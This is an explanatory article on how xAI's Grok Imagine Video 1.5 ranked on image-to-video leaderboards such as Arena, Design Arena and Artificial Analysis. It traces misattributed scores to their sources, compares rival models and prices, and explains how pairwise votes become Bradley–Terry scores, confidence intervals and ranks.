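# How Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked on video-generation leaderboards

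## The release and what was reported about its rank

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 is an AI model that turns a still image into a short video with sound. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it in stages between the end of May and the middle of June 2026. Reports that month ranked it first or second in the world at this task, and the scores in circulation ranged from 1,113 to 1,473. The scores come from real leaderboards, but some reports attributed a score to the wrong one, and one widely copied figure appears to belong to an older xAI model.

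The task is image-to-video generation, in which the user supplies a starting image and a written instruction, and the model animates the image. In text-to-video generation, the user supplies only the instruction, so the model also has to invent the scene. Magic Hour (2026), a site that republishes leaderboard scores, makes the same distinction. One reason to rank the two tasks separately is that viewers of an image-to-video clip can check whether the face and the lighting still match the starting image.

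Most of the rankings come from votes. The operator of a leaderboard shows people two videos made from the same input, hides the models' names, and asks which video they prefer. A "board" is one leaderboard for one task, with its own votes and scale, and an operator can run several. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has one image-to-video board for clips with sound and another for silent clips. In late October 2026, H3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, had scores of 1,140 with sound and 1,356 without in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Both scores are correct, but they can't be compared because each board has its own scale, so a score is almost meaningless unless its board is named.

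### What the model does

In June, the user gave the model one image and a prompt describing the motion and, optionally, the camera move, pacing and sound. According to xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), the model keeps the input's detail and lighting, so the clip continues the picture rather than reinterpreting it. For longer videos, xAI suggests preparing a frame for each shot, animating each frame and joining the clips. The post includes sample code for generating a ten-second push-in on a battlefield helmet with embers drifting past. The maximum resolution was 720p (720 pixels high).

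xAI's two release posts give no maximum length. The figure of 15 seconds comes from resellers and blogs, among them Basenor's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), on the news page of a shop for Tesla accessories, which puts the previous limit at 10 seconds. Basenor also describes the model's internal architecture in some detail. Neither of xAI's posts contains any of that, and *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Grok Imagine 1.0, reported that xAI had disclosed nothing about how it built that model. The architecture claims deserve less trust than the clip length, which any paying user can check.

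Sound is the feature that matters most for the rankings. xAI says in its general release post, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), that the model generates sound effects, ambience and dialogue in the same pass as the picture, and that speech is clearer and better synchronised than before. Voters can't take any of this into account on leaderboards that show videos without sound.

The model had no text-to-video mode at launch, and in June it could only generate 720p video from an image. On 1 August, Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, recorded three additions under the same model name: text-to-video, 1080p output, and reference-to-video, in which reference images or a preset voice guide the clip. xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5*, the model's page for developers, now lists text, images and audio as inputs and gives a price for 1080p. A June score and an October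 score under this name may therefore refer to slightly different services.

### Dates and names

Sources give several launch dates, most of which match a real step in the release. Basenor gives a version identifier ending in 2026-05-30. *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Tops Global Rankings* (2026), from the technology site KOCPC, dates the preview to 31 May. xAI posted about the preview on 3 June and opened the model to developers through its API, the interface other software uses to call the model. Basenor reports that on 4 June Musk said Grok Imagine 1.5 had officially launched and shared an AI-made trailer for the *Iliad*. General release followed on 16 June.

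Early on 17 June (UTC), Tech Dev Notes reported that xAI's documentation had dropped the "-preview" suffix, with price and rate limits unchanged. xAI described the model as out of preview and did not mention a retrained version. This suggests that the early scores, which came from votes on the preview before the general release, also apply to the released model, but it doesn't prove that the two are identical.

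The 16 June release also included Video 1.5 Fast, which went into the Grok website and phone apps. xAI says it makes a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 seconds for the previous model. Developers get the version without "Fast" in its name. Artificial Analysis lists the model under that name, so a person trying the app in June was probably not using the version on the leaderboard.

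The developer's name has also changed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. In May, China Daily (2026) reported Musk's statement that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX". The company's account on the social network X took the new name on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). By August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed the developer as SpaceXAI, while older leaderboards still list the same developer as xAI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported on 4 October that Musk plans to rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump asked for the term "Super Intelligence".

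### The reports of June 2026

xAI made no claim about rank in either of its posts. It named no leaderboard and no rival, and it compared the model only with its own predecessor. "Our best image-to-video models yet" is a statement about xAI's product line. Journalists supplied the competitors: The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, set the model against Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Google's Veo in its report on the preview.

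The company did claim first place on social media. Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* (2026) relays an 8 June post from @grok, the chatbot's account on X. According to the post, the preview led the image-to-video board of Design Arena, a public voting site run by Arcada Labs, with a score of 1,357, 49 points ahead of Seedance 2.0 and its faster variant. Blockchain.News treats the post as an xAI announcement, which seems fair because the same account posted the 3 June notice that opened the preview to developers.

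The second-place ranking comes from the 22 June issue of RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026), a trade newsletter, and refers to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for image-to-video with sound. Seedance 2.0 led with 1,194, followed by Grok Imagine Video 1.5 with 1,113 and Alibaba's Wan 2.7 with 1,092. RCTV added that xAI had claimed first place on this board and that the live board did not support the claim, but it gave no source for xAI's claim. The 1,113 score looks sound, since Artificial Analysis showed the model at 1,110 in August, although newer models had by then pushed it down to fourth.

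Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked first on Design Arena on 8 June and second on Artificial Analysis two weeks later. These rankings don't conflict, because different people voted on different videos. Two other reports also place the model first, but each gives a score that doesn't fit the leaderboard it names.

One report put the model in first place on the Artificial Analysis board at its debut, with a score of "1404 ±6". The earliest copy found is a reseller's product page, Atlas Cloud's *Grok Imagine Video v1.5 Image-to-Video*, which was online by 1 June. Basenor and KOCPC repeated the figure within the week. The other report put the model first on the "Image-to-Video Arena" with a score of about 1,330. Blockchain.News published that score and ranking on 17 June. A day later, WinBuzzer's *xAI Releases Grok Imagine Video 1.5 for AI Video Creators* gave "around 1,330" but placed the model only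 "near the top". Arena, a large public voting site formerly known as LM Arena, runs a board called Image-to-Video Arena, but its own score for version 1.5 is 1,473.

| Figure | Who printed it | Board it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,473 | Arena | Arena, image-to-video |
| 1,357 | xAI's @grok account, relayed by Blockchain.News | Design Arena, image-to-video |
| 1,404 ±6 | Atlas Cloud, Basenor, KOCPC and RCTV, as an Artificial Analysis debut | Arena, image-to-video, on 6 March 2026, where it is the score of an earlier xAI model (inferred) |
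| About 1,330 | Blockchain.News and WinBuzzer, as an Arena score | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video without sound (inferred) |

### Where 1,404 came from

On 6 March 2026, nearly three months before version 1.5 existed, an xAI model led the Arena (2026) image-to-video board with a score of 1404±6 from 66,616 votes. The score and margin of error exactly match those reported for version 1.5's supposed debut. None of the sites that printed the figure credits the March board, so the claim that they took it from there is an inference, though a strong one.

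The margin of error is the best evidence that the score on Atlas Cloud's page did not come from Artificial Analysis. The margin shrinks as votes come in, and it takes a great many to reach ±6, but the page already showed ±6 when version 1.5 had been out for two days at most. On the Artificial Analysis board with sound, the model still had a margin of ±8 in August, after more than two months and 5,890 samples. The score is also too high for Artificial Analysis. In Magic Hour's copy of Artificial Analysis data from 6 April, the top image-to-video score was 1,356. In late October, the top model on Artificial Analysis's silent board, the higher-scoring of its two, had 1,368.

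Basenor and KOCPC report the 1,404 score alongside a 52-point gain over version 1.0, which would put version 1.0 at 1,352. Magic Hour's April copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists xAI's earlier model at 1,333, and Arena had an earlier xAI model at 1,404 in March. The gain is more consistent with Arena's score of 1,473 for version 1.5, which would put version 1.0 at 1,421, not far above the March score. Someone probably combined a correct gain from Arena with an outdated Arena score and credited both to Artificial Analysis.

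The error about Artificial Analysis may come from confusion with the earlier model, Grok Imagine 1.0, which entered that site's rankings in first place for both text-to-video and image-to-video, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Atlas Cloud's page labels its text as a vendor's description, which suggests xAI wrote it, but the words "Artificial Analysis Video Arena Image-to-Video leaderboard" link to a review on the blog of DeeVid, another AI video site. The error may have started in that review, or the review may have repeated it from an earlier source.

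RCTV correctly reported the second place but also repeated the 1,404 figure, calling it a "June 8 debut score" that had "settled" to 1,113 as votes accumulated. Early scores do drift, but a fall of 291 points is almost fifty times the stated margin of error. The date is also wrong, since Atlas Cloud, Basenor and KOCPC had all published the number before 8 June. The @grok post about Design Arena appeared that day, and RCTV may have merged the two stories.

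### Where 1,330 came from

The source of the "about 1,330" figure is harder to trace. It can't be a current Arena score, because the model has 1,473 there. The closest match for version 1.5 is its August score of 1,328 on the silent board at Artificial Analysis. But that was two months after the figure was published, and a rounded number can easily match by coincidence.

The score that Blockchain.News and WinBuzzer printed may be the new model's from the silent-video leaderboard, but it fits the old model's score from months before about as well. Basenor's *Grok Imagine Takes Gold* reports that the old model scored 1,329 for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, the highest score there. Magic Hour's April copy of the leaderboard has 1,333. Blockchain.News' claim of first place slightly favors the old model, which ranked first when it scored 1,329.

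Design Arena is a third candidate, because Basenor's article calls one of its boards "Image-to-Video Arena" and the new model led that board on 8 June. For the scores to match, the model's would have had to drop from 1,357 to 1,330 in nine days, which is possible on a board still collecting votes for a new entry.

The boards' similar names make this kind of mistake easy. Arena has an Image-to-Video Arena, Artificial Analysis has a Video Arena, and Design Arena has boards that go by both names. Arena's records also don't establish when version 1.5 joined its image-to-video board. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has an entry for Wan 2.7 on 23 June but none for the Grok preview in late May or June. The first entry containing "grok-imagine-video-1.5" is from 5 September, when Arena added an "agent" version to its text-to-video board.

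## The rival models, and where OpenAI stands

In *xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Sets Benchmark in AI Video*, the Blockchain.News article that put the model at 1,330, Zhang (2026) also claimed that it had outperformed Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and OpenAI's Sora in blind user evaluations. Veo and Seedance were competing at image-to-video that spring. The comparison with Sora is odder, because OpenAI had closed the Sora app in April and its models had competed mostly at text-to-video.

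### The field in June 2026

Google, ByteDance, Alibaba, Kuaishou (which makes Kling), MiniMax and Black Forest Labs make most of the models that matter for the rankings. The prices below mostly come from Artificial Analysis's image-to-video boards with sound in August and October. A dash means the leaderboards give no resolution. All of these models generate sound, except possibly Kling 4.0, whose Arena entry doesn't cover it.

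| Model | Maker | Released | Out by June 2026? | Resolution | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Google | October 2025 | Yes | 1080p | $24.00 |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | February 2026 | Yes | 720p, 1080p | $20.16 in August, $10.08 in October (both 1080p) |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | February 2026 | Yes | 480p, 720p at launch | $9.07 in August (720p), $22.45 in October |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Alibaba | April 2026 | Yes | – | $13.20 in August, $14.40 in October |
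| Wan 2.7 | Alibaba | April 2026 | Yes | – | $9.00 in August |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | May 2026 | In Google's apps; for developers from 30 June | 720p | $6.00 in August |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | Alibaba | June 2026 | Launched that month | – | $9.90 in August, $10.80 in October |
| H3 | MiniMax | July 2026 | No | 768p | $7.80 in August, $4.80 in October |
| FLUX 3 | Black Forest Labs | July 2026 | No | – | $17.40 in October |
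| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | July 2026 | No | 720p on Arena | $34.12 in October |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | August 2026 | No | – | $12.00 in October |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 27 August 2026 | No | Up to 4K, upscaled | $9.12 in October |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | November 2026 (from its identifier) | No | – | $1.54 per video (Arena's median) |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 5 November 2026 | No | 360p to 4K | About $4.17 (720p) or $6.24 (1080p) |

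Artificial Analysis dates Veo 3.1 to January 2026, but Design Arena's *Changelog* (2025) lists it as added to that site on 17 October 2025, so January is probably when Google updated it. Artificial Analysis also dates Seedance 2.0 to March, a month after ByteDance launched it in China.

Seedance 2.0 was the strongest rival in June. According to ByteDance Seed's own technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with two-channel sound and accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 took a single image at the time. However, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ByteDance's editing app CapCut blocks starting images that contain real faces. Six Hollywood studios had complained to ByteDance after a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt circulated.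 It was unclear whether the block also covered people who used the model through other companies' services.

The timing of Gemini Omni Flash's release may have helped xAI. According to Agentpedia, Google put the model into the Gemini app, its Flow video tool and YouTube Shorts in May. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* reported then that developers would have to wait some weeks for access and pricing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* dates that access to 30 June, eight days after RCTV reported xAI's second place on Artificial Analysis. Omni Flash was not in the top three that RCTV printed, but by August it ranked above version 1.5 on the same board. The most likely explanation is that Artificial Analysis voters had not yet seen it in June.

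### HappyHorse's anonymous debut

A model can appear on a leaderboard before developers have access to it, however. Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 led one while still in a closed test, before the public knew who had made it.

Cutout.Pro's *Why HappyHorse-1.0 Hit #1 on the AI Video Leaderboard* reports that the model appeared on Artificial Analysis on 7 or 8 April 2026, with no company attached, and took first place in both text-to-video and image-to-video within hours. *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on the developer site DEV, reproduces a text-to-video board from 8 April that lists the model's creator only as "HappyHorse". Wallstreetcn's *Mysterious "Happy Horse" Dominates Leaderboard, Crushing Seedance 2.0* (2026) collected that day's guesses about its origin, which included Alibaba and an optimised version of a model called daVinci-MagiHuman. By 10 April Artificial Analysis had named Alibaba-ATH,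 one of Alibaba's AI units, as its creator. Dao Insights' *HappyHorse 1.0* reported that Alibaba also confirmed this.

Hiding the maker shouldn't change the votes, because voting is blind. HappyHorse had 5,062 samples on 8 April, about a day after its entry appeared, while Grok Imagine Video 1.5 needed more than two months to collect roughly that many on the board with sound. Artificial Analysis had probably been gathering votes on HappyHorse before it published the entry, which would also explain how a new name could start at the top.

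HappyHorse 1.0's first-place ranking initially meant little to people who wanted to use the model. In June, two months after the model's debut, Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard still listed the price as "Coming soon".

### Models that came later

Seven of the models in the table came out after the June rankings. Only MiniMax's H3 has open weights, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, and Arena lists it under MiniMax's community licence. Black Forest Labs followed FLUX 3 with FLUX 3 Max in October. Artificial Analysis lists Max at $2.55 a minute, far cheaper than FLUX 3, though that price is for 720p video.

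Google replaced its model twice in under three months. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced the first update on 27 August. It let developers extend a scene, fix the first and last frames of a clip, and upscale the result to 4K. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30% price cut on 5 November. According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), Google has sent all requests for version 1.1 to version 1.2 since 3 December. Arena's board of 1 December ranks the two versions separately, so one of its top five entries is now a model that developers can't call.

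### OpenAI and Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on 24 March that OpenAI would close the app, the website and the API, and that Sora had been using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites press reports that daily users had fallen from about a million at launch to under 500,000, and that the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. OpenAI and Disney also wound down a partnership built around Sora, under which Disney was to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

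OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April as the closing date for the Sora app and website and 24 September for the API. In June, consumers could no longer use Sora but developers still could, so a leaderboard could still have generated new Sora clips.

The day after the announcement, Musk wrote that xAI was "doubling down" on video and that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic", as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). Version 1.5 came out in preview about two months later.

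OpenAI's Sora models had done well at text-to-video. In March 2026, Arena (2026) ranked OpenAI models fourth, ninth and 34th in that category, and xAI's earlier model sixth. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* placed Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro on either side of the earlier Grok model, with the three too close to separate. It listed Sora 2 Pro at $30.00 a minute and the Grok model at $4.20. Version 1.5 was on neither leaderboard because it had no text-to-video mode yet, so these results can't support Zhang's claim.

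OpenAI has no models on Arena's image-to-video boards from December 2025 or from February, March and October 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked 31 image-to-video models with sound in August, and none was OpenAI's. These boards alone provide no basis for the claim about Sora.

Design Arena is the exception, having added Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro on 6 October 2025. Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), which copied several boards on 6 April, lists them eighth and ninth on Design Arena's image-to-video board, with 1,248 points each. It gives no image-to-video score for either model on Arena or Artificial Analysis. Sora 2 could evidently animate a still image, so a missing feature doesn't explain why those two sites left it out.

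Version 1.5 led Design Arena's board on 8 June with a score of 1,357. If the Sora models were still listed, they were almost certainly below it, since they would have had to gain more than 100 points in two months to catch up. The other two models Zhang named also fit Design Arena's board. Seedance 2.0 was behind version 1.5 there but ahead of it on Artificial Analysis, so Design Arena best fits the whole claim.

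The claim is still weak, because Zhang doesn't say which board the comparison with Sora comes from. Design Arena sometimes removes models that rank last or that their makers have replaced, so the April copy doesn't prove that Sora was on the board in June. Version 1.5 could also have ranked higher without anyone comparing the two models directly, since each could have earned its score against other models. The evidence supports little more than that version 1.5 probably ranked above Sora 2 on one public board. By then, Sora 2 was about eight months old and had been discontinued.

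OpenAI doesn't seem to have returned to the field. When it set the API's closing date, it gave no direct replacement for Sora 2 in its list of retired models, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI scales back Sora as it retires older video tools*. A spokesperson told Engadget that the Sora team would keep studying world simulation for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). No OpenAI model appears among the leaders on Arena's image-to-video board of 1 December 2026.

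### What version 1.5 costs

Three prices for Grok Imagine Video 1.5 are in circulation, each for a different resolution. xAI charges developers $0.08 per second at 480p, $0.14 at 720p and $0.25 at 1080p, plus $0.01 for the starting image. Without the image charge, a minute of video costs $4.80, $8.40 or $15.00.

The last two are Artificial Analysis's figures from August and October. In both months, a footnote labels the column as the price of 1080p video, but $8.40 is xAI's 720p price. The 1080p option was new in August, and Artificial Analysis had probably not updated the entry yet. The rise from $8.40 to $15.00 reflects the change in resolution, and there is no sign that xAI raised its rates. The @grok post of 8 June, which Blockchain.News relayed, already listed $0.08 a second at 480p. Seedance 2.0's rise from $9.07 to $22.45 probably has the same cause, since the 720p label on its August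 entry is gone in October.

The price often quoted for Grok Imagine, $4.20 a minute, is for the earlier model. Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard listed that model at $4.20 and version 1.5 at $8.40, twice as much. Zhang wrote that the price was "unchanged at $0.06 per second", but that matches none of xAI's rates for version 1.5.

Arena's December page instead gives the median cost of one video, which is $1.12 for version 1.5 and $0.56 for the earlier model. These equal the prices of eight seconds at 720p, so Arena's Grok clips are probably eight seconds long and the medians seem to exclude the charge for the image. Other models' clips seem to be longer. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash's median of $0.70 matches TrustList's price for ten seconds at 720p, and H3's $1.30 matches its August price for ten seconds.

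Arena's cost column is therefore slightly misleading as a price comparison. Version 1.5 looks 60% more expensive per video than Omni 1.2 Flash, but it costs twice as much per second. It was cheaper than its June rivals. At 720p, Seedance 2.0 cost a little more than version 1.5, going by the August prices, and Veo 3.1 cost nearly three times as much as version 1.5. Google's November price of about $4.17 a minute at 720p is roughly what xAI charged for its previous model.

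## How votes become a score and a rank

On 8 June, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 led Seedance 2.0 by 49 points on Design Arena. Two weeks later, it trailed Seedance 2.0 by 81 points on Artificial Analysis. A gap in points corresponds to an expected win rate. If the scores are right, Design Arena's voters prefer the Grok clip about 57% of the time when the two models are compared, and Artificial Analysis's evaluators prefer the Seedance clip about 61% of the time.

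### From points to win rates

A blind pairwise vote contains very little information: which two models made the videos, and which video the voter liked better. Most voted leaderboards turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a single number for its strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one competitor beats the other. The chance that model i beats model j is

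$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where R is a model's score. With equal scores the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. If model i is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 1/10 and the chance is 10/11, or 90.9%. The 400 comes from Arpad Elo's rating system for chess, and leaderboards keep it so that their scores look like chess ratings.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed to rule out a coin toss (rounded) | Example from June |
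|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.9% | 12,900 | – |
| 21 | 53.0% | 1,050 | Version 1.5 over Wan 2.7 on Artificial Analysis |
| 49 | 57.0% | 200 | Version 1.5 over Seedance 2.0 on Design Arena |
| 52 | 57.4% | 170 | Version 1.5 over version 1.0, according to Basenor and KOCPC |
| 80 | 61.3% | 75 | Seedance 2.0 over version 1.5 on Artificial Analysis (81 points) |

Most of the leads reported in June were modest. A 52-point gain over version 1.0 means voters would still pick the older model's clip about 43% of the time.

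### Fitting all the votes at once

Suppose that model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and voters never compare A with C. Each 60-to-40 result corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A ends up about 141 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. In the same way, version 1.5 could rank above Sora 2 on a board even if no voter had compared the two.

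With dozens of models, no set of scores fits all the results exactly, so the operator has to find the set that fits best. The usual method is maximum likelihood. The software starts with some set of scores and adjusts them until no other set would make the votes that people actually cast more probable. Each model's number of wins then equals the number that the formula predicts from the opponents it faced. A model that wins half its votes against strong rivals therefore gets a higher score than one that wins half against weak rivals. LMArena, as Arena then called itself, published its code for this calculation, so anyone with the votes can repeat it.

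The Elo system, used for chess ratings, updates a player's rating after each game by adding K × (result − expected result), where K is a constant that sets the size of the step. Suppose K is 32 and two models, A and B, both start at 1,000. If A wins the first vote, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. If B wins the second, it rises to 1,001.5 and A falls to 998.5. B finishes ahead because its win came later, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit would rate the two equally because each won once.

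Elo gives extra weight to recent games, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. Arena used Elo when it launched as Chatbot Arena in 2023, and dropped it that December. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it had every past vote and that most AI models don't change between votes. Scores never settle when they are updated game by game, which Arena has since described as both a benefit and a drawback. There is also some evidence that Elo is less accurate. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well four rating systems predicted the next vote in Arena's data, and Elo trailed the others by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

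The scores are still called "Elo", but they are no longer calculated with the Elo method. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Arena's scores come from a Bradley–Terry fit rescaled to Elo's range. Artificial Analysis also calls its scores "Elo" and also fits all its votes at once.

The assumption that a model doesn't change is somewhat weak for models that run on a company's servers. When LMSYS scored two versions of GPT-4 separately instead of pooling their votes, the older version scored 49 points higher, though LMSYS couldn't rule out that its users had changed in the meantime. Any board that switched to Grok Imagine Video 1.5's newer 1080p output and kept its earlier votes would be combining votes on two slightly different products.

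New models also have fewer votes than old ones. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. The researchers warned that a new model could look stronger than it was. To correct for uneven matchups, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair, so that frequent pairings don't dominate the fit. This weighting can't make up for the votes that a new model hasn't received yet.

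### What a tie does

LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by the browser games they build, does the same when a voter marks both games as bad. Under this rule, the win rate given by the formula includes half of the ties. If 30% of votes are ties, a 52-point lead means about 42% wins, 30% ties and 28% losses.

Other operators don't offer a tie option, which can change the gap between two models even when voters' preferences are the same. According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, evaluators select the video they prefer. If the undecided 30% in the example had to choose, and split in the same proportion as everyone else, the 52-point lead would grow to about 75 points.

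A tie pulls two models' scores together, which is reasonable only if the models are about equally good. Tang and colleagues doubt that ties show this. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in their three Arena datasets were ties, but models with similar ratings hardly tied more often than models with very different ones. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests, where presumably any model would do well enough. Leaving ties out of the rating updates improved a Bradley–Terry system's predictions by a relative 1.1%. That gain is small, and none of the datasets contains generated video, so ties probably don't decide the order on a video leaderboard.

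### Why scores from two boards can't be compared

The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score doesn't change that difference, because (Rj + 100) − (Ri + 100) = Rj − Ri, so the predicted win rates and the fit to the votes don't change either. The votes alone therefore can't determine whether the best model should have 1,100 points or 1,500.

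The operator has to set the overall level of the scores by convention. Some operators fix the score of one model, the anchor, and measure every other model against it. Artificial Analysis, for example, sets the 1080p Pro version of Kling 3.0 to 1,000 on its text-to-video boards. Arena normally multiplies its fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a rescaling it calls "purely cosmetic". *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark of six text-to-video models, instead sets the average score to 1,500, so a model's score depends on which other models are listed. Dropping the weakest model, which has 1,355 points, would lower the other five scores by 29 points each, even if no votes changed.

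The formula works only for scores from the same leaderboard. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 has 1,473 points on Arena and had 1,357 on Design Arena, and applying the formula to those two scores would give the model a 66% win rate against itself.

The gap between two models' scores can be compared across leaderboards more reliably than the scores themselves, because each gap corresponds to a win rate. The comparison is still rough when the leaderboards use different prompts or treat ties differently.

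### Margins of error

If a leaderboard collected its votes again, it would get slightly different scores, and a confidence interval estimates how different. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap. The operator draws votes at random from the ones already cast, putting each back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some votes appear more than once and others not at all. The operator fits the scores to this new set and repeats the procedure, often 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% confidence interval. Inbasekar and colleagues used this method with 2,696 votes from seven people. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast scored 1,614, with an interval from 1,595 to 1,635.

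Arena replaced the bootstrap in July 2025 with a formula that gave almost the same intervals with far less computation. A rougher formula can estimate how many votes a given margin requires. Between evenly matched models, one point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength has a margin of about ±681/√n points. A thousand votes give ±22, and halving the margin takes four times as many votes. For the 5,890 samples that version 1.5 had on Artificial Analysis in August, the formula gives ±9, close to the ±8 on the leaderboard.

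Arena's margins can be much wider than the rough formula gives. The xAI model that led Arena's board in March had a margin of ±6 from 66,616 votes, where the formula gives ±3. This is probably partly because Arena reweights votes, which it says widens its intervals.

If two models are 6 points apart and each score has a 95% margin of ±11 points, each score has a standard error of about 5.6 points, because a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5.6² + 5.6²), or about 8 points, which is larger than the lead. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −10 to +22 points. With no prior reason to favour either model, the probability that the leading model is better is a little over three in four, which is too weak to support a claim of first place.

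Confirming a 6-point lead would take many more votes, because the expected win rate is 50.9%, less than one percentage point above an even split. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for win rates, and by that method the two models would need roughly 12,900 votes against each other. In August, version 1.5 had fewer than half that many against all 30 of its rivals combined. Even 12,900 votes would give only an even chance of a clear result, since the observed win rate will fall short of 50.9% about half the time. Votes against shared opponents also count, but they are less efficient, and each model would need around 26,000 of them.

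### From intervals to ranks

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position when the scores are sorted, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and the worst rank the model could hold:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest.

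For example, in Inbasekar and colleagues' results, Hunyuan v1.5, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, is fifth, with an interval from 1,443 to 1,482. Three models have intervals entirely above 1,482, so its best possible rank is fourth. Four models, including those three, have intervals that reach above 1,443, so its worst is fifth. They treat the models ranked third to fifth as tied, because the fourth-ranked model's interval touches or overlaps those of both its neighbours. But by Arena's rule Hunyuan can't be third, because its interval ends 18 points below the third-ranked model's.

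Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is cautious because two models with margins of ±11 need a gap of 22 points before their intervals separate, while a gap of 16 points would be significant in a direct test of the difference. Artificial Analysis instead simulates the whole leaderboard to get the range of ranks on its overall text-to-video boards.

All these ranges account only for chance variation in which votes came in. They don't measure whether the voters resemble the people who will use the model, or whether a developer tested several versions and published the best one.

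### When one number isn't enough

If models A and C from the earlier example also meet, and C wins 60 of 100 votes, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each model has won 100 of its 200 votes, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, even though voters favoured one model 60 to 40 each time.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such circles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. For example, a video model may beat one rival because its speech is better, then lose to another whose motion looks more natural. Circular preferences also occur when AI systems do the judging. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the researchers compared all 20 models with one another before fitting the scores. This keeps the ranking from depending on one arbitrary opponent, but it still reduces each model to a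 single number.

Models are also good at different things, which an overall rank doesn't show. In a separate part of *WORLDJEN*, an AI model graded the videos on 16 qualities. Hunyuan v1.5 came last in physical mechanics but scored 4.52 out of 5 for keeping a subject's appearance consistent, just behind the two leaders at 4.59. Its fifth place overall would mislead someone who wanted to animate a portrait.

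Voters also disagree with each other. On average, any two of Inbasekar and colleagues' annotators made the same choice on 66.9% of pairs. One annotator, a co-author of the paper, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. If the others were about as consistent, most of the disagreement between annotators reflects different tastes rather than careless voting. A Bradley–Terry score averages over those tastes, so it can shift when the mix of voters changes.

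When voters disagree about which answers are better, the ranking is more likely to change on a board with more models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared how crowdworkers and screened experts judged the same AI-written answers. The two groups preferred different answers on 29.8% of items but ranked the six models in the same order. The same amount of disagreement had a 0.86 probability of changing the order of a ten-model board. Artificial Analysis ranked 31 image-to-video models with sound in August.

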